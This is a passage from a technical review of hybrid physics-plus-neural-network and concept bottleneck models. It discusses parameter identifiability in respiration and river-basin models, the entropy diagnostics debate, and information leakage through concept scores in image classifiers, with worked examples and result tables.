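The difference grew when Cohrs and colleagues added dropout, a regulariser that randomly disconnects parts of a network during training. End-to-end training then substantially overestimated Q10 in small samples, and its estimates approached the true value of 1.5 only slowly as the sample grew. A plausible explanation is that dropout made the network too rigid to follow the seasonal cycle, and the fit compensated by raising Q10 because warm weather and high base respiration tend to coincide. Double machine learning was barely affected. Results were similar with a penalty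 on large weights instead of dropout, and with true Q10 values of 1.25 and 1.75. In the unidentifiable model with temperature as an input, dropout moved the estimates closer to 1.5, which shows how much they depended on the regulariser.

They also applied the methods to 4,331 real night-time measurements. At night plants don't photosynthesise, so the carbon dioxide leaving the ecosystem comes from respiration alone.

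| Method | Temperature an input to base respiration? | Simulated data, true Q10 of 1.5 | Real data, average Q10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end training | Yes | 2.1 to 2.3 on average | 2.8 |
| End-to-end training | No | Approaches 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Double machine learning | No | Approaches 1.5 with fewer data | 1.4 |

Judging by Q10 alone, 4 degrees of warming would raise respiration by about 14% if Q10 is 1.4 and by about 51% if it is 2.8. On the real data, repeated end-to-end runs gave Q10 values between 2.5 and 3.5 with temperature as an input and between 1 and 2 without it. An analyst who ran only one version would see a range that excluded the other version's values.

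The double machine learning results agree with earlier work by Mahecha and colleagues, who found values of about 1.41 ± 0.1 after controlling for the season. This agreement is only weak support for the method, because the end-to-end average (1.32 before rounding) is also just inside that range.

### What the causal assumptions decide

Double machine learning gives a single answer because the analyst has decided in advance which effects of temperature count as part of Q10. Cohrs and colleagues treat the season as a confounder, a common cause of temperature and respiration. They treat air dryness as a mediator, because warmth dries the air and lack of water slows respiration. Controlling for dryness removes this indirect effect, so their Q10 measures only the direct and immediate effect of temperature. An analyst who wanted the total effect of warming would not control for dryness, and would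 estimate a different quantity also called Q10.

The method also requires the analyst to have measured every relevant confounder. If warm spells bring fresh plant growth that none of the variables record, the estimate of Q10 will include the effect of that growth. Controlling for the wrong variable can also cause bias, for example a mediator that shares an unmeasured cause with respiration, or a variable that both temperature and respiration influence. We can't tell from respiration data whether base respiration depends on temperature, because the algebra above shows that the two possibilities are indistinguishable. And if the real response to temperature is not exponential, the slope becomes an average over the temperatures at the tower, and the model is again misspecified.

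The approach suits only models in which the outcome equals a known function of one variable, multiplied by that variable's effect, which may vary, plus an unknown function of other variables. Cohrs and colleagues used it to separate photosynthesis from respiration in measurements of net carbon exchange at 36 sites, treating photosynthesis as the effect of light. The typical squared correlation with an established method was 0.96 for photosynthesis but only 0.62 for respiration. For respiration, the squared correlation between two established methods was itself only 0.73, and nobody has direct measurements that could show which method is closest to the truth.

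### Flat minima and priors

Many grey-box models don't have the form that double machine learning requires, and for some it is unclear how to measure the network's contribution. Takeishi's 2026 method doesn't require that measurement. It looks for network weights that can change slightly without increasing the error much. If a wrong value of the theory's parameter fits only because the network compensates precisely, a small change in the weights should spoil the fit. At each training step, the method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the error most, calculates the adjustment that would best reduce the error there, and applies it to the original weights. It doesn't move the theory's parameters this way, because if changing them barely affected the error, the data couldn't determine their values.

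The table gives the typical error in the theory's parameters. In the last two rows, the parts of the model aren't simply added together, so the penalty in the middle column is on the difference between the full model and a version with little or no network.

| System | Penalty on large weights | Penalty on the network's contribution | Flat minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.0026 | 0.0004 | 0.0040 |
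| Two reacting chemicals | 0.00007 | 0.00013 | 0.00028 |
| Spring with a cubic force | 0.134 | 0.187 | 0.013 |
| Images of a pendulum | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.058 |
| Real wind tunnel | 0.695 | 0.044 | 0.022 |

No method was best in every case, and prediction error was a poor guide to which method had found the right parameter. In the wind tunnel, where the reference value comes from the creators of the data set, penalising the network's contribution reduced the parameter's error from 0.696 without a regulariser to 0.044, while the prediction error fell only from 53.1 to 52.8. For the pendulum, the same kind of penalty gave the most accurate frequency but made the prediction error nearly five times as large as it was without the penalty.

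Preferring flat minima also assumes that the missing process is simple for the chosen network to represent. Takeishi acknowledges that the method may not find the correct value, and adds that what counts as correct depends on beliefs about how the data arose.

*Variational Grey-Box Dynamics Matching* (Singh, Lavda and colleagues, 2026) puts such beliefs into a prior distribution. Its model infers a distribution over the physical parameters from each stretch of data, and training penalises any departure from the prior. Training is also faster because it avoids solving the equations repeatedly. On four simulated systems, the model forecast better than an earlier grey-box model and three models without physics. These forecasts are not evidence about the parameters, for the reason Takeishi and Kalousis proved. If the network can compensate for any parameter value, the data cannot distinguish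 between values, so the estimate will largely repeat the prior.

### What identifiability proofs add

Mathematical analysis can show before any training whether a parameter is identifiable. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, do this for equations that contain an unknown function. If a quantity X changes at the rate f(X) − dX, with both the function f and the decay rate d unknown, then a change in f can offset any change in d, so even unlimited, noise-free data determine only the total rate of change. They conclude that the theoretical term in this type of model contributes no knowledge, and that fitting the model is equivalent to fitting a network with no theory.

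Identifiability can return when the unknown function lacks access to something that the parameter affects. In one of their examples, two quantities activate each other and decay at the same rate d:

dX₁/dt = f(X₂) − dX₁ and dX₂/dt = X₁ − dX₂.

Suppose an experimenter can observe only X₂. Solving the second equation for X₁ and substituting into the first gives

X₂″ + 2d · X₂′ + d² · X₂ = f(X₂),

where the primes mark derivatives over time. The function f depends on X₂ but not on its speed of change, so it can't imitate the term 2d · X₂′. That term determines d, after which the equation determines f. Removing temperature from the respiration network works in the same way.

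Small changes to the model can undo this. If the two quantities decay at different rates, c and d, observations of X₂ determine only the sum c + d. Rates of 0.8 and 0.3 then fit exactly as well as 0.6 and 0.5, provided that f gains an extra 0.06 · X₂. Measuring X₁ instead identifies both rates and f, as long as f is invertible over short ranges and not a straight line. Prior knowledge can also make a parameter identifiable. In a predator-prey model, Loman and colleagues require the unknown interaction to vanish when either species is absent. This makes the prey's growth rate identifiable when both species are observed, much as fixing the crowding function at zero density did for cells.

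The unknown function may also lie between the system and the measuring instrument. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps*, consider a decaying substance measured by a meter with an unknown scale. A substance that decays at rate 1, read by a meter that shows the amount, gives the same readings as one that decays at rate 2, read by a meter that shows the square root of the amount. If the substance is also produced at a constant, unknown rate, the decay rate becomes identifiable, because the amount now settles towards a steady level and the readings settle at the decay rate whatever the scale. The production rate and the scale remain unidentifiable, so a parameter can keep its meaning even when other parts of the model do not.

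In *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2026) obtain identifiability from data on several related systems. Their theorem covers the network's hidden variables, up to a linear transformation, but not the physical parameter. For a pendulum with three unknown influences, it requires at least seven systems with different settings. In their simulations, an older grey-box model reconstructed the observed swings about as well as theirs, with an error of 0.027 against 0.029. When the same pendulum started from a different position, the older model's error was 1.74 and theirs was 0.069. Predicting a new experiment can therefore expose a wrong division between theory and network that can't be detected from the original data, but it can't help when two divisions give the same predictions everywhere, as in the respiration model.

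Most of these proofs assume perfect data. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto, 2026) measures how well limited data determine each weight and parameter, and uses the result to choose the network's size. For a simulated oscillator, splitting the same number of observations between two experiments with different starting points, instead of using one experiment, reduced the widest confidence interval from 881% of the estimate to 278%. Removing small, poorly determined weights reduced it to 84%. This removal helps only if the smaller network can still represent the missing process, so it carries the same risk as fixing the exponent in a growth model. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (2025) offers a similar practical check by comparing the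 functions learned in many separate fits. The check works mainly for functions of a single input, but an ecosystem's base respiration depends on several.

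## Soil and river parameters set by a neural network: good forecasts from an implausible model

In the respiration model, the neural network supplied one unknown term and Q10 stayed constant. Hydrologists also build grey-box models in which the network sets the named parameters and can change them every day. A parameter that should describe the soil can then take whatever value produces the right river flow that day. To see how far this can go, *To bucket or not to bucket?* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) joined the same kind of network to a plausible model of a river basin, an oversimplified one and a deliberately absurd one. All three combinations forecast river flow well.

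### A storage model with daily parameters

A river basin is the land that drains to one point on a river. Hydrologists often model it as a few connected stores of water, called buckets. Rain and melted snow fill the stores, evaporation and outflow empty them, and the equations conserve water. The plausible model, the Simple Hydrological Model (SHM), has a store for snow, one for the upper soil, and three that feed the river at different speeds. The slowest of these three is the baseflow store.

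SHM has eight named parameters. Two of them control how much of the water entering the soil passes on towards the river:

outflow = inflow · (s / s_max)^β,

where s is the water in the soil, s_max is the most it can hold and β sets the shape of the response. If the soil holds 100 mm out of a possible 200 mm and β is 2, a quarter of the incoming water passes on.

The ordinary version of SHM keeps its eight parameters constant for each basin, while in the hybrid version a long short-term memory network (LSTM) sets them for each day. An LSTM processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward in internal numbers called hidden states. Its inputs here are daily rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation, along with 22 fixed attributes of the basin. The last layer converts the hidden states into eight parameter values, each within a preset range, and SHM uses them to calculate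 the flow. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error in the calculated flow, without comparing the model's output with any other measurements.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues trained one network on British basins with data from 1980 to 1997 and tested it on 669 of them with data from 1998 to 2008. They scored the forecasts with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − average observed)².

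A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that always gives the average flow scores 0. A score of 0.84 means the squared error is 16% of the flow's variance.

### Forecasts from three structures

The oversimplified model has a single bucket. The absurd one, named "NonSense", sends rain first into the baseflow store, then into the next slowest store, and finally into the upper soil, from which it reaches the river. The table gives the median score across the basins.

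| Structure | Alone, with constant parameters | With parameters set daily by the network |
|---|---|---|
| SHM (plausible) | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| No structure (LSTM alone) | n/a | 0.87 |

With the network setting its parameters, the absurd model beat the ordinary version of SHM in 60% of basins. It also did better in 60 basins with little human influence on the river, with a median of 0.82 compared with 0.76 for SHM alone. An analyst who ranked the hybrids by score would put the single bucket above the model that most hydrologists would choose.

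This is possible because the bucket's outflow is Q = S/k, where S is the stored water and k is the recession parameter, which should describe how slowly the basin drains. As long as the bucket holds some water, setting k to S/Q produces any positive flow Q exactly. If the bucket holds 100 mm, a k of 50 releases 2 mm in a day and a k of 10 releases 10 mm, and both values are well inside the permitted range of 1 to 500. A network that can predict the flow from the weather can therefore produce that flow by setting k, which then reflects the network's forecast more than how slowly the basin drains.

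Conservation of water still limits the network, which can delay water or release it early but can't create any. An LSTM alone can correct for biased rainfall records, which a hybrid mostly cannot do. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suggest this is why 44 basins scored below zero with the SHM hybrid, compared with 3 for the LSTM alone. The bucket has a second parameter that multiplies evaporation by a factor between 0 and 1.5, which loosens this limit and may help explain why the bucket outscored SHM.

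### A check on soil moisture

A common argument for hybrid models is that they also estimate quantities they were not trained on. If the water in a model's soil store rises and falls with real soil moisture, that suggests the store is correctly named. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared each model's soil store with ERA5-Land, a reanalysis that reconstructs past conditions from a physical model and weather observations. The median correlation was 0.86 for the SHM hybrid, 0.82 for the single bucket and 0.85 for the absurd model, so the high correlation is weak evidence for SHM's structure.

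The check could not separate good structures from bad because soil moisture depends strongly on rainfall and evaporation, which every model received as inputs. Almost any store that fills when it rains and empties when it is dry will follow the reanalysis, whatever happens to the water afterwards. SHM with constant parameters also had a median correlation of 0.86, so soil moisture did not improve when its flow forecasts improved from 0.76 to 0.84.

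Correlation is also a lenient measure because it doesn't change when every value in a series is doubled. It therefore can't show whether a soil store holds the right amount of water or whether s_max is right. A more useful check would use a variable that models with the wrong structure predict poorly. Running a deliberately bad model through the same check, as was done here, is a simple way to find out whether the check is strict enough.

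### Fast swings in a parameter

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues point out that if a structure described a basin perfectly, the best parameters would stay constant from day to day. The network can influence the flow only through the parameters, so it can correct the structure only by changing them.

They compared two basins. In basin 15016, s_max and β rise in dry periods and fall in wet ones, which reduces outflow from the soil in summer and increases it in winter. The baseflow parameter also follows the seasons, which is consistent with dry soil conducting water poorly. In basin 9002, most of the parameters they examined swing rapidly. The network raised the score there from 0.73 to 0.90, a gain four times as large as in basin 15016.

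Rapid swings in the parameters are hard to reconcile with their names. With 100 mm of water in the soil and β at 2, lowering s_max from 200 mm to 125 mm raises the share of water that passes on from 25% to 64%. That may be the right correction for one storm, but the capacity of real soil doesn't fall by more than a third overnight, so the parameter is compensating for something the model leaves out.

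A slow, seasonal change is harder to interpret. It could reflect a real change in the basin, or it could compensate for an error that follows the seasons. Poudel and Steinschneider (2026) studied 531 basins in the United States in *An argument for parsimony in differentiable hydrologic models*. They suggest that the variation over time in parameters inferred by an LSTM may instead come from equifinality, where different parameter values give equally good forecasts.

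### Measuring the network's activity

Looking at parameters one basin at a time is slow, and models with different parameters are hard to compare. Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, proposed a single number for how much a network has to do when joined to a given structure. They use differential entropy, a measure of how widely a quantity varies:

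H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx,

where p is the distribution of the quantity's values over time. For values spread evenly over a range of width w, the entropy is log w. It is 0 for a width of 1 and −4.6 for a width of 0.01, and it falls without limit as the quantity approaches a constant.

Measuring the entropy of the parameters themselves gives misleading comparisons. An extra parameter that hardly varies adds a large negative number to the total, so adding a useless parameter can lower a model's entropy. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore measure the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states, since every model they compare has the same number of them. They compare each hybrid with an LSTM that predicts the flow with no structure attached. On their interpretation, a hybrid with lower entropy than this LSTM has a structure that makes the network's task easier, and one with higher entropy has a structure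 that the network must work around.

They first tested the measure on artificial flows, for which they knew the true model. They generated these flows from weather records for five British basins, using a single store with outflow Q = S^β/k, where β = 1.2 and k = 24, and a factor of 0.8 on evaporation. They then combined neural networks with several model structures. All the hybrids reproduced the flow almost perfectly, so the score did not distinguish between them.

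| Structure | Parameters set by the network | Hidden-state entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The true equation | Nearly constant, at the true values | Lowest |
| The true equation with an unnecessary threshold | Threshold near zero, the rest near their true values | Below the LSTM alone |
| One store with linear outflow and an overflow | k varies with the flow | Above the LSTM alone |
| Two stores with linear outflow | Both recession parameters vary with the flow | Highest |

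The third row can be checked by hand. If we ignore the overflow, a linear store with outflow S/k matches the true outflow S^1.2/24 only if k = 24/S^0.2, so k is 12 when the store holds 32 mm and 8 when it holds 243 mm. The recession parameter has to fall as the basin gets wetter because it compensates for the missing exponent. The fitted values of k did fall at high flows and rise at low ones.

### Basins where the absurd model did best

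On the real British basins, the structures rarely helped. The LSTM alone had the lowest entropy in 91% of the 671 basins, and the SHM hybrid had the lowest in only 8. The median entropy was −151 for the LSTM alone, −128 for the absurd hybrid, −113 for SHM and −111 for the single bucket. Stretching the range of each of the 64 hidden states by a factor of about 1.8 would raise the entropy from −151 to −113. These comparisons are less clean than the ones with artificial data because the models did not forecast the real basins equally well.

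The absurd structure thus needed less compensation than the plausible one in a typical basin. In basin 73014 it had the lowest entropy, while SHM's was higher than that of the LSTM alone. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues examined the stores to find out why. In the absurd hybrid, the level of the baseflow store hardly changed, so water effectively bypassed it. The soil's capacity, s_max, followed the amount of water in the soil so closely that any new water overflowed at once. It averaged 83.5 mm, compared with 398.6 mm in the version with constant parameters. The three stores behaved much like a single store with a delay, which is a reasonable description of a river basin but not the structure the modeller wrote down. The parameter named "soil capacity" was controlling the release of water rather than describing how much the soil could hold.

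The network also altered SHM in this basin. It left the baseflow store unused and sent most of the water through the fast store, even though SHM with constant parameters already forecast the flow well. The two versions' predicted flows look alike, so a plot of the forecasts would not reveal the change. In *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?*, Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026) conclude that it is "risky at best" to claim that a model is interpretable because its structure was prescribed.

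### What low entropy can establish

In *Review for HESS manuscript* (2025), an anonymous referee objected to this use of entropy: "Entropy measures variability, not correctness." Parameters may need to vary because the data are noisy or because the basin itself changes. A network may also bypass a badly flawed component, which could lower the entropy without making the model more realistic. The referee also asked how hybrid models could produce sensible soil moisture if they ignored the physics, and argued that letting every parameter vary had given the network too much freedom from the start. Blougouras and Jiang (2025), reviewing the same paper, made the similar point that low entropy may only mean the network has found a convenient way to match the flow.

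In their *Reply to RC2* (2025), Álvarez Chaves and colleagues answered that they meant entropy as a diagnostic tool, not as a score for choosing models. On soil moisture, they pointed to the absurd model's correlation of 0.85. This answers the referee's question well, because it shows that sensible soil moisture is weak evidence for a structure. It doesn't show that the network ignored SHM's physics. The referee had proposed a more direct test, which was to take an artificial basin with known internal variables and check whether a wrong structure gets them wrong. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues left that to future work.

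In a second report, the referee warned that the results could still mislead readers. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues replied in a further *Author's response* (2025) that low entropy does indicate an adequate structure, and that comparisons are fair because every model uses an identical LSTM. They are more cautious in the published paper, where they accept that low entropy alone does not mean that a structure is realistic or that the network has preserved it, and tell analysts to inspect the parameters and stores as well. The results for basin 73014 support the referee on this point, since the structure with the lowest entropy there was one that the network had rebuilt.

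Some ambiguity remains even with identical networks. A network whose hidden states are half as large can often give nearly the same output if the weights applied to them are twice as large. Halving the values of 64 hidden states lowers their entropy by 44, which is more than the gap between the median entropies of SHM and the standalone LSTM. Training the networks in the same way makes such differences in scale less likely, but the hybrids and the standalone LSTM have different output layers, which could affect the scale of the hidden states.

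### How much meaning a sound structure keeps

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues conclude that daily parameters "partially" compromise a model's interpretability. Their main evidence that some interpretability remains is that soil moisture in the SHM hybrid had a median correlation of 0.96 with soil moisture in SHM alone. The network had changed the parameters without changing the basic behaviour of the soil store. Some of that agreement must come from the weather data that both versions share.

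Individual basins give stronger evidence. In basin 85001, SHM scored 0.900 with constant parameters and 0.923 with daily ones, while the LSTM alone scored 0.921. The hybrid's entropy was −133, compared with −119 for the LSTM. Basin 94001 shows the same pattern. The network had little to correct in these basins, so the structure accounts for most of the forecast. The artificial test also showed that a network given the right equation can recover the true parameters without altering how the equation behaves.

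One remedy is to let fewer parameters vary. In response to the referee, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues made only β variable and kept SHM's other seven parameters constant. The forecasts were slightly better than with all eight constant, but worse than with all eight variable. The entropy was higher than with all eight variable, which they attribute to the network having to correct the whole model through one parameter. Entropy therefore doesn't measure how many parameters have kept the meaning of their names, since it rose even though seven of them could no longer vary from day to day.

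Another option is to keep every parameter constant and improve the structure. Poudel and Steinschneider found that the average of 16 copies of a storage model with constant parameters forecast about as well as a similar ensemble with parameters from an LSTM. But each basin then has 16 values for its soil capacity, which makes the name harder to interpret for a different reason. When they also replaced the basin descriptions with physically meaningless values, forecasts for other years in the same basins were about as good. The network may have been using the descriptions to recognise each basin rather than to work out its parameters from its soil and climate.

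*From hydrological laws to catchment models* (Xia, 2026) presents a model without daily parameters or multiple copies. Xia started from a simple storage model and used AI agents to help find and test refinements, each based on a hypothesis about a missing process. The final model has 35 constant parameters per basin. On 602 British basins its median score was 0.863, compared with 0.869 and 0.862 for two LSTMs, and it scored higher than both on 505 Australian basins not used in its development. Forecasts of this quality therefore don't require a network that changes parameters every day. But constant parameters can still absorb errors, as the growth rate of the cells did, so the score alone doesn't show that the 35 parameters measure what they are named after.

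## Concept scores in image classifiers: labels that carry unlabelled information

In the river models, a network chose new values for the named parameters each day. A concept bottleneck model similarly computes a new set of named numbers for each image. Its first stage, a neural network, scores the image for each concept on a list that people wrote, such as "black wings" or "bone spur". A simpler second stage predicts the class, such as a bird's species, from those scores alone, so the scores should show why the model chose that class. But a score that predicts its concept accurately can also contain information that its label doesn't describe, which researchers call leakage.

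### Three ways to train the two stages

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models for two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists assess. The other was to identify 200 species in 11,788 photographs of birds, using 112 yes-or-no concepts. If g is the first stage and f the second, the prediction for an image x is f(g(x)). They trained the two stages in three ways:

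- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts from the image, and f learns separately to predict the class from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** g learns in the same way, and then f learns to predict the class from g's scores.
- **Joint:** both stages learn at once, minimising the error in the class plus λ times the error in each concept. A small λ gives priority to the class.

| Training on the bird photographs | Species error | Average concept error |
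|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint (λ = 0.01) | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 17.5% | n/a |

Joint training looks best on both measures, but it is also the only method that rewards the first stage for putting extra information about the class into the scores.

### An incomplete list of concepts

The design assumes that the listed concepts capture everything in the image that is relevant to the class. If the list omits something relevant, the model is misspecified, because no parameter setting could reproduce the classes if each score represented only its concept. The scores can carry the missing information because a number between 0 and 1 can encode more than whether a concept is present.

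Suppose half the animals in a data set are plain, a quarter are striped and red, and a quarter are striped and blue. Each group is a separate species, but "striped" is the only concept on the list. If a classifier's only input is the true "striped" label, it can at best identify every plain animal and guess between the two striped species, so it is right 75% of the time.

Suppose joint training gives "striped" a score of 0.9 for red striped animals, 0.6 for blue striped ones and almost 0 for plain ones. Rounded to yes or no, the score is correct for every animal. But it also encodes the colour of the striped animals, so the second stage can separate the two striped species at 0.75 and identify every species correctly.

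The usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 instead of 1 add 0.154 to the average concept loss, while guessing between the striped species would add 0.347 to the average class loss. Leakage therefore lowers the total loss when λ is below 0.347/0.154, or about 2.25. Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for the birds. Leakage can still lower the total loss at a larger λ, because scores of 0.99 and 0.98 raise the limit to about 46, provided that the second stage can distinguish such close values.

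### Early demonstrations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models on the knee x-rays with only one concept each and compared them with a predictor given the true value of the same concept. Across the ten concepts, the typical error in the arthritis grade ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 for the predictor and from 0.44 to 0.50 for the jointly trained models. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so removing nine of them made little difference. Models trained independently or sequentially had errors much closer to those of the predictor given the true concept.

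Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a photograph affected each score. The "wing pattern" score depended on the whole bird, and the "leg colour" score did not depend on the leg. They caution that the mapping methods may be unsuited to these models. The labelling may also explain the result, because Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same concept labels. A network could therefore predict the "leg colour" label correctly by recognising the species from the bird's head.

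Leakage can occur even if nothing in training rewards it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a first stage to recognise handwritten fours and fives, using images that contained neither. They then trained a second stage to tell odd digits from even ones using the first stage's two scores. Both concepts were absent from every image, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", and that distance differs between a one and an eight.

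In another experiment, they drew three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. The model had concepts for the signs of the first two numbers but not the third. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The true signs of the first two numbers determine the answer only when they agree, and otherwise both answers are equally likely, so those signs alone give an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUC of about 0.75.

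Mahinpei and colleagues then added an unnamed unit to the model to represent the missing concept. The unit did not reliably represent it, and the named scores still carried unlabelled information. Training rewards correct answers regardless of which unit holds the information, so adding a unit does not by itself keep unlabelled information out of the named scores.

### Why correcting a score is a stronger test

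Concept accuracy shows only that the concept can be recovered from the score. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the score may also contain other information. In the worst case, it could encode the entire image and still predict its concept perfectly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a "young" score that encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male". As with interpretational confounding in the social sciences, the score's fitted meaning differs from its assigned one.

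Koh and colleagues proposed interventions, in which a person replaces a wrong concept score with the true value and the second stage recalculates the class. An intervention also tests what the scores mean. Unlike the soil-moisture check on the river models, it changes the named quantity and shows how the rest of the model uses it. On the x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

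In the striped-animal example, an intervention exposes the leakage. If a user confirms that a blue animal is striped, its stripe score rises from 0.6 to 1, and the second stage classifies it as red. Doing this for every animal lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, even though everything the user enters is true.

No single number would have been right, because "striped" corresponds to two different scores. Almudévar and colleagues make the general point that if a score contains information beyond its concept, the concept does not determine what the score should be. To enter "yes", people commonly use the 95th percentile of the training scores, which here is 0.9, the score of a red animal.

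An intervention can also fail without leakage. A second stage trained on predicted scores may respond badly to exact values that weren't in its training data. Koh and colleagues use this to explain why independent training gave the best x-ray grades when they corrected all ten concepts, but slightly worse ones when they corrected none. They also found that interventions helped less when the second stage was linear, and could not explain why. A failed intervention therefore shows that the second stage doesn't use the score as its label implies, but it doesn't show why.

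A successful intervention on a concept score also doesn't show that the concept causes the outcome. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help to predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score could then make the predicted grade more accurate, even though reducing the patient's swelling would not change the disease.

### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure is the accuracy a model has beyond what the true concepts allow, which *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses as its definition of leakage. For the striped animals it is 25 percentage points. Other measures use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for these models, adopts a score from Parisini and colleagues called concept-to-label leakage:

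CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ is the predicted concept, c the true one, y the class, I the mutual information and H(y) the total uncertainty about the class. The three species have an uncertainty of 1.5 bits. The true concept removes 1 bit and the leaking score removes all 1.5, so CTL is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

Because CTL subtracts one total from another, it can miss a leak when the score also loses other information. Suppose the score were 0.9 for red striped animals and 0.4 for all the others. It would remove 0.81 bits of uncertainty, less than the true concept does, so CTL would be zero, even though the score separates red striped animals from blue ones. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead measures what the scores add for someone who already knows the yes-or-no concepts, I(y; ĉ | c). With the true concepts as c, this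 is 0.5 bits for both versions of the score.

A low CTL can also mean that the model does not use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated CTL for four designs, with one training run each. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer representations of each concept scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts.

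Information is also hard to estimate from limited data. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the stability of their leakage measure on synthetic data depended on which classifier they used to estimate it.

Another test scrambles the concepts so that their names no longer apply. A model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than chance, which is 10% on a task with ten classes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test and found strong leakage in a "label-free" model, whose concept labels come from software that matches text to images rather than from people. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why meaningless concepts can work. If a network describes each image with d numbers that separate the classes, a multiple of d random concepts will very probably separate them too.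 The paper proposes arranging the concepts in a tree of decisions, so that separating the classes would take many more random concepts.

### Yes-or-no concepts and penalties

The most direct remedy is to pass only a yes or no for each concept to the second stage, which is called using hard concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the class. Accuracy was high with ordinary scores, and it fell to about 50% with hard concepts, as it should.

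Hard concepts can reduce accuracy somewhat on real tasks. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared them with ordinary (soft) scores on the bird photographs, and counted the concepts as correct only if the model got all 112 right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
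| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The third row is consistent with the low concept error that Koh and colleagues reported for the same λ. An average error of 3.1% over 112 concepts means three or four mistakes per image, so a model with this average error can still almost never get every concept in an image right.

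The last row covers leakage that remains even when the list of concepts is complete. A first stage that predicts each concept separately can't represent that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other, and soft scores can make up for this. Havasi and colleagues instead predicted the concepts one after another, each depending on those before it. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, but training took about five times as long on the birds and seven times as long on a set of hospital records. Some of the gain from hard concepts may come from the second stage, which was more flexible in the hard models for birds than in the soft ones.

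*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that information can still leak through hard concepts that are irrelevant to the task. Mahinpei and colleagues had found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than one might expect. A pattern of fifty answers can identify a species even when each answer carries little information.

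A penalty can discourage leakage while keeping the scores continuous. Almudévar and colleagues add a term that measures how far a score is from a fixed target, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Red and blue striped animals share a target, so any difference between their scores adds to the loss. If the penalty worked perfectly, accuracy on the three species would fall back to 75%, because the scores would no longer carry information about colour. In practice, such penalties may reduce leakage without eliminating it. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that, in models that combine text and images, a method with a leakage penalty lowered leakage about the class from 0.208 to 0.145 and roughly halved the error in the concepts.

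### A side channel for what the list omits

Havasi and colleagues also added a side channel for the missing information, made up of unnamed yes-or-no units that the model learns alongside the named concepts. They estimate how much the side channel is needed with a completeness score, which is the information that the named concepts hold about the class divided by the information that the concepts and the image together hold about it. For the striped animals the score is 1/1.5, or 0.67, which suggests that the list of concepts lacks something important.

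When part of the concept list was removed, the side channel made hard models as accurate as soft ones. Users can also average over the side channel's possible values to get a prediction that depends only on the named concepts. Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel might spoil interventions, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* states that it does. But in Havasi and colleagues' experiments, interventions were about as effective as in a model trained on the full list, except on the bird images when training used only one or two groups of concepts.

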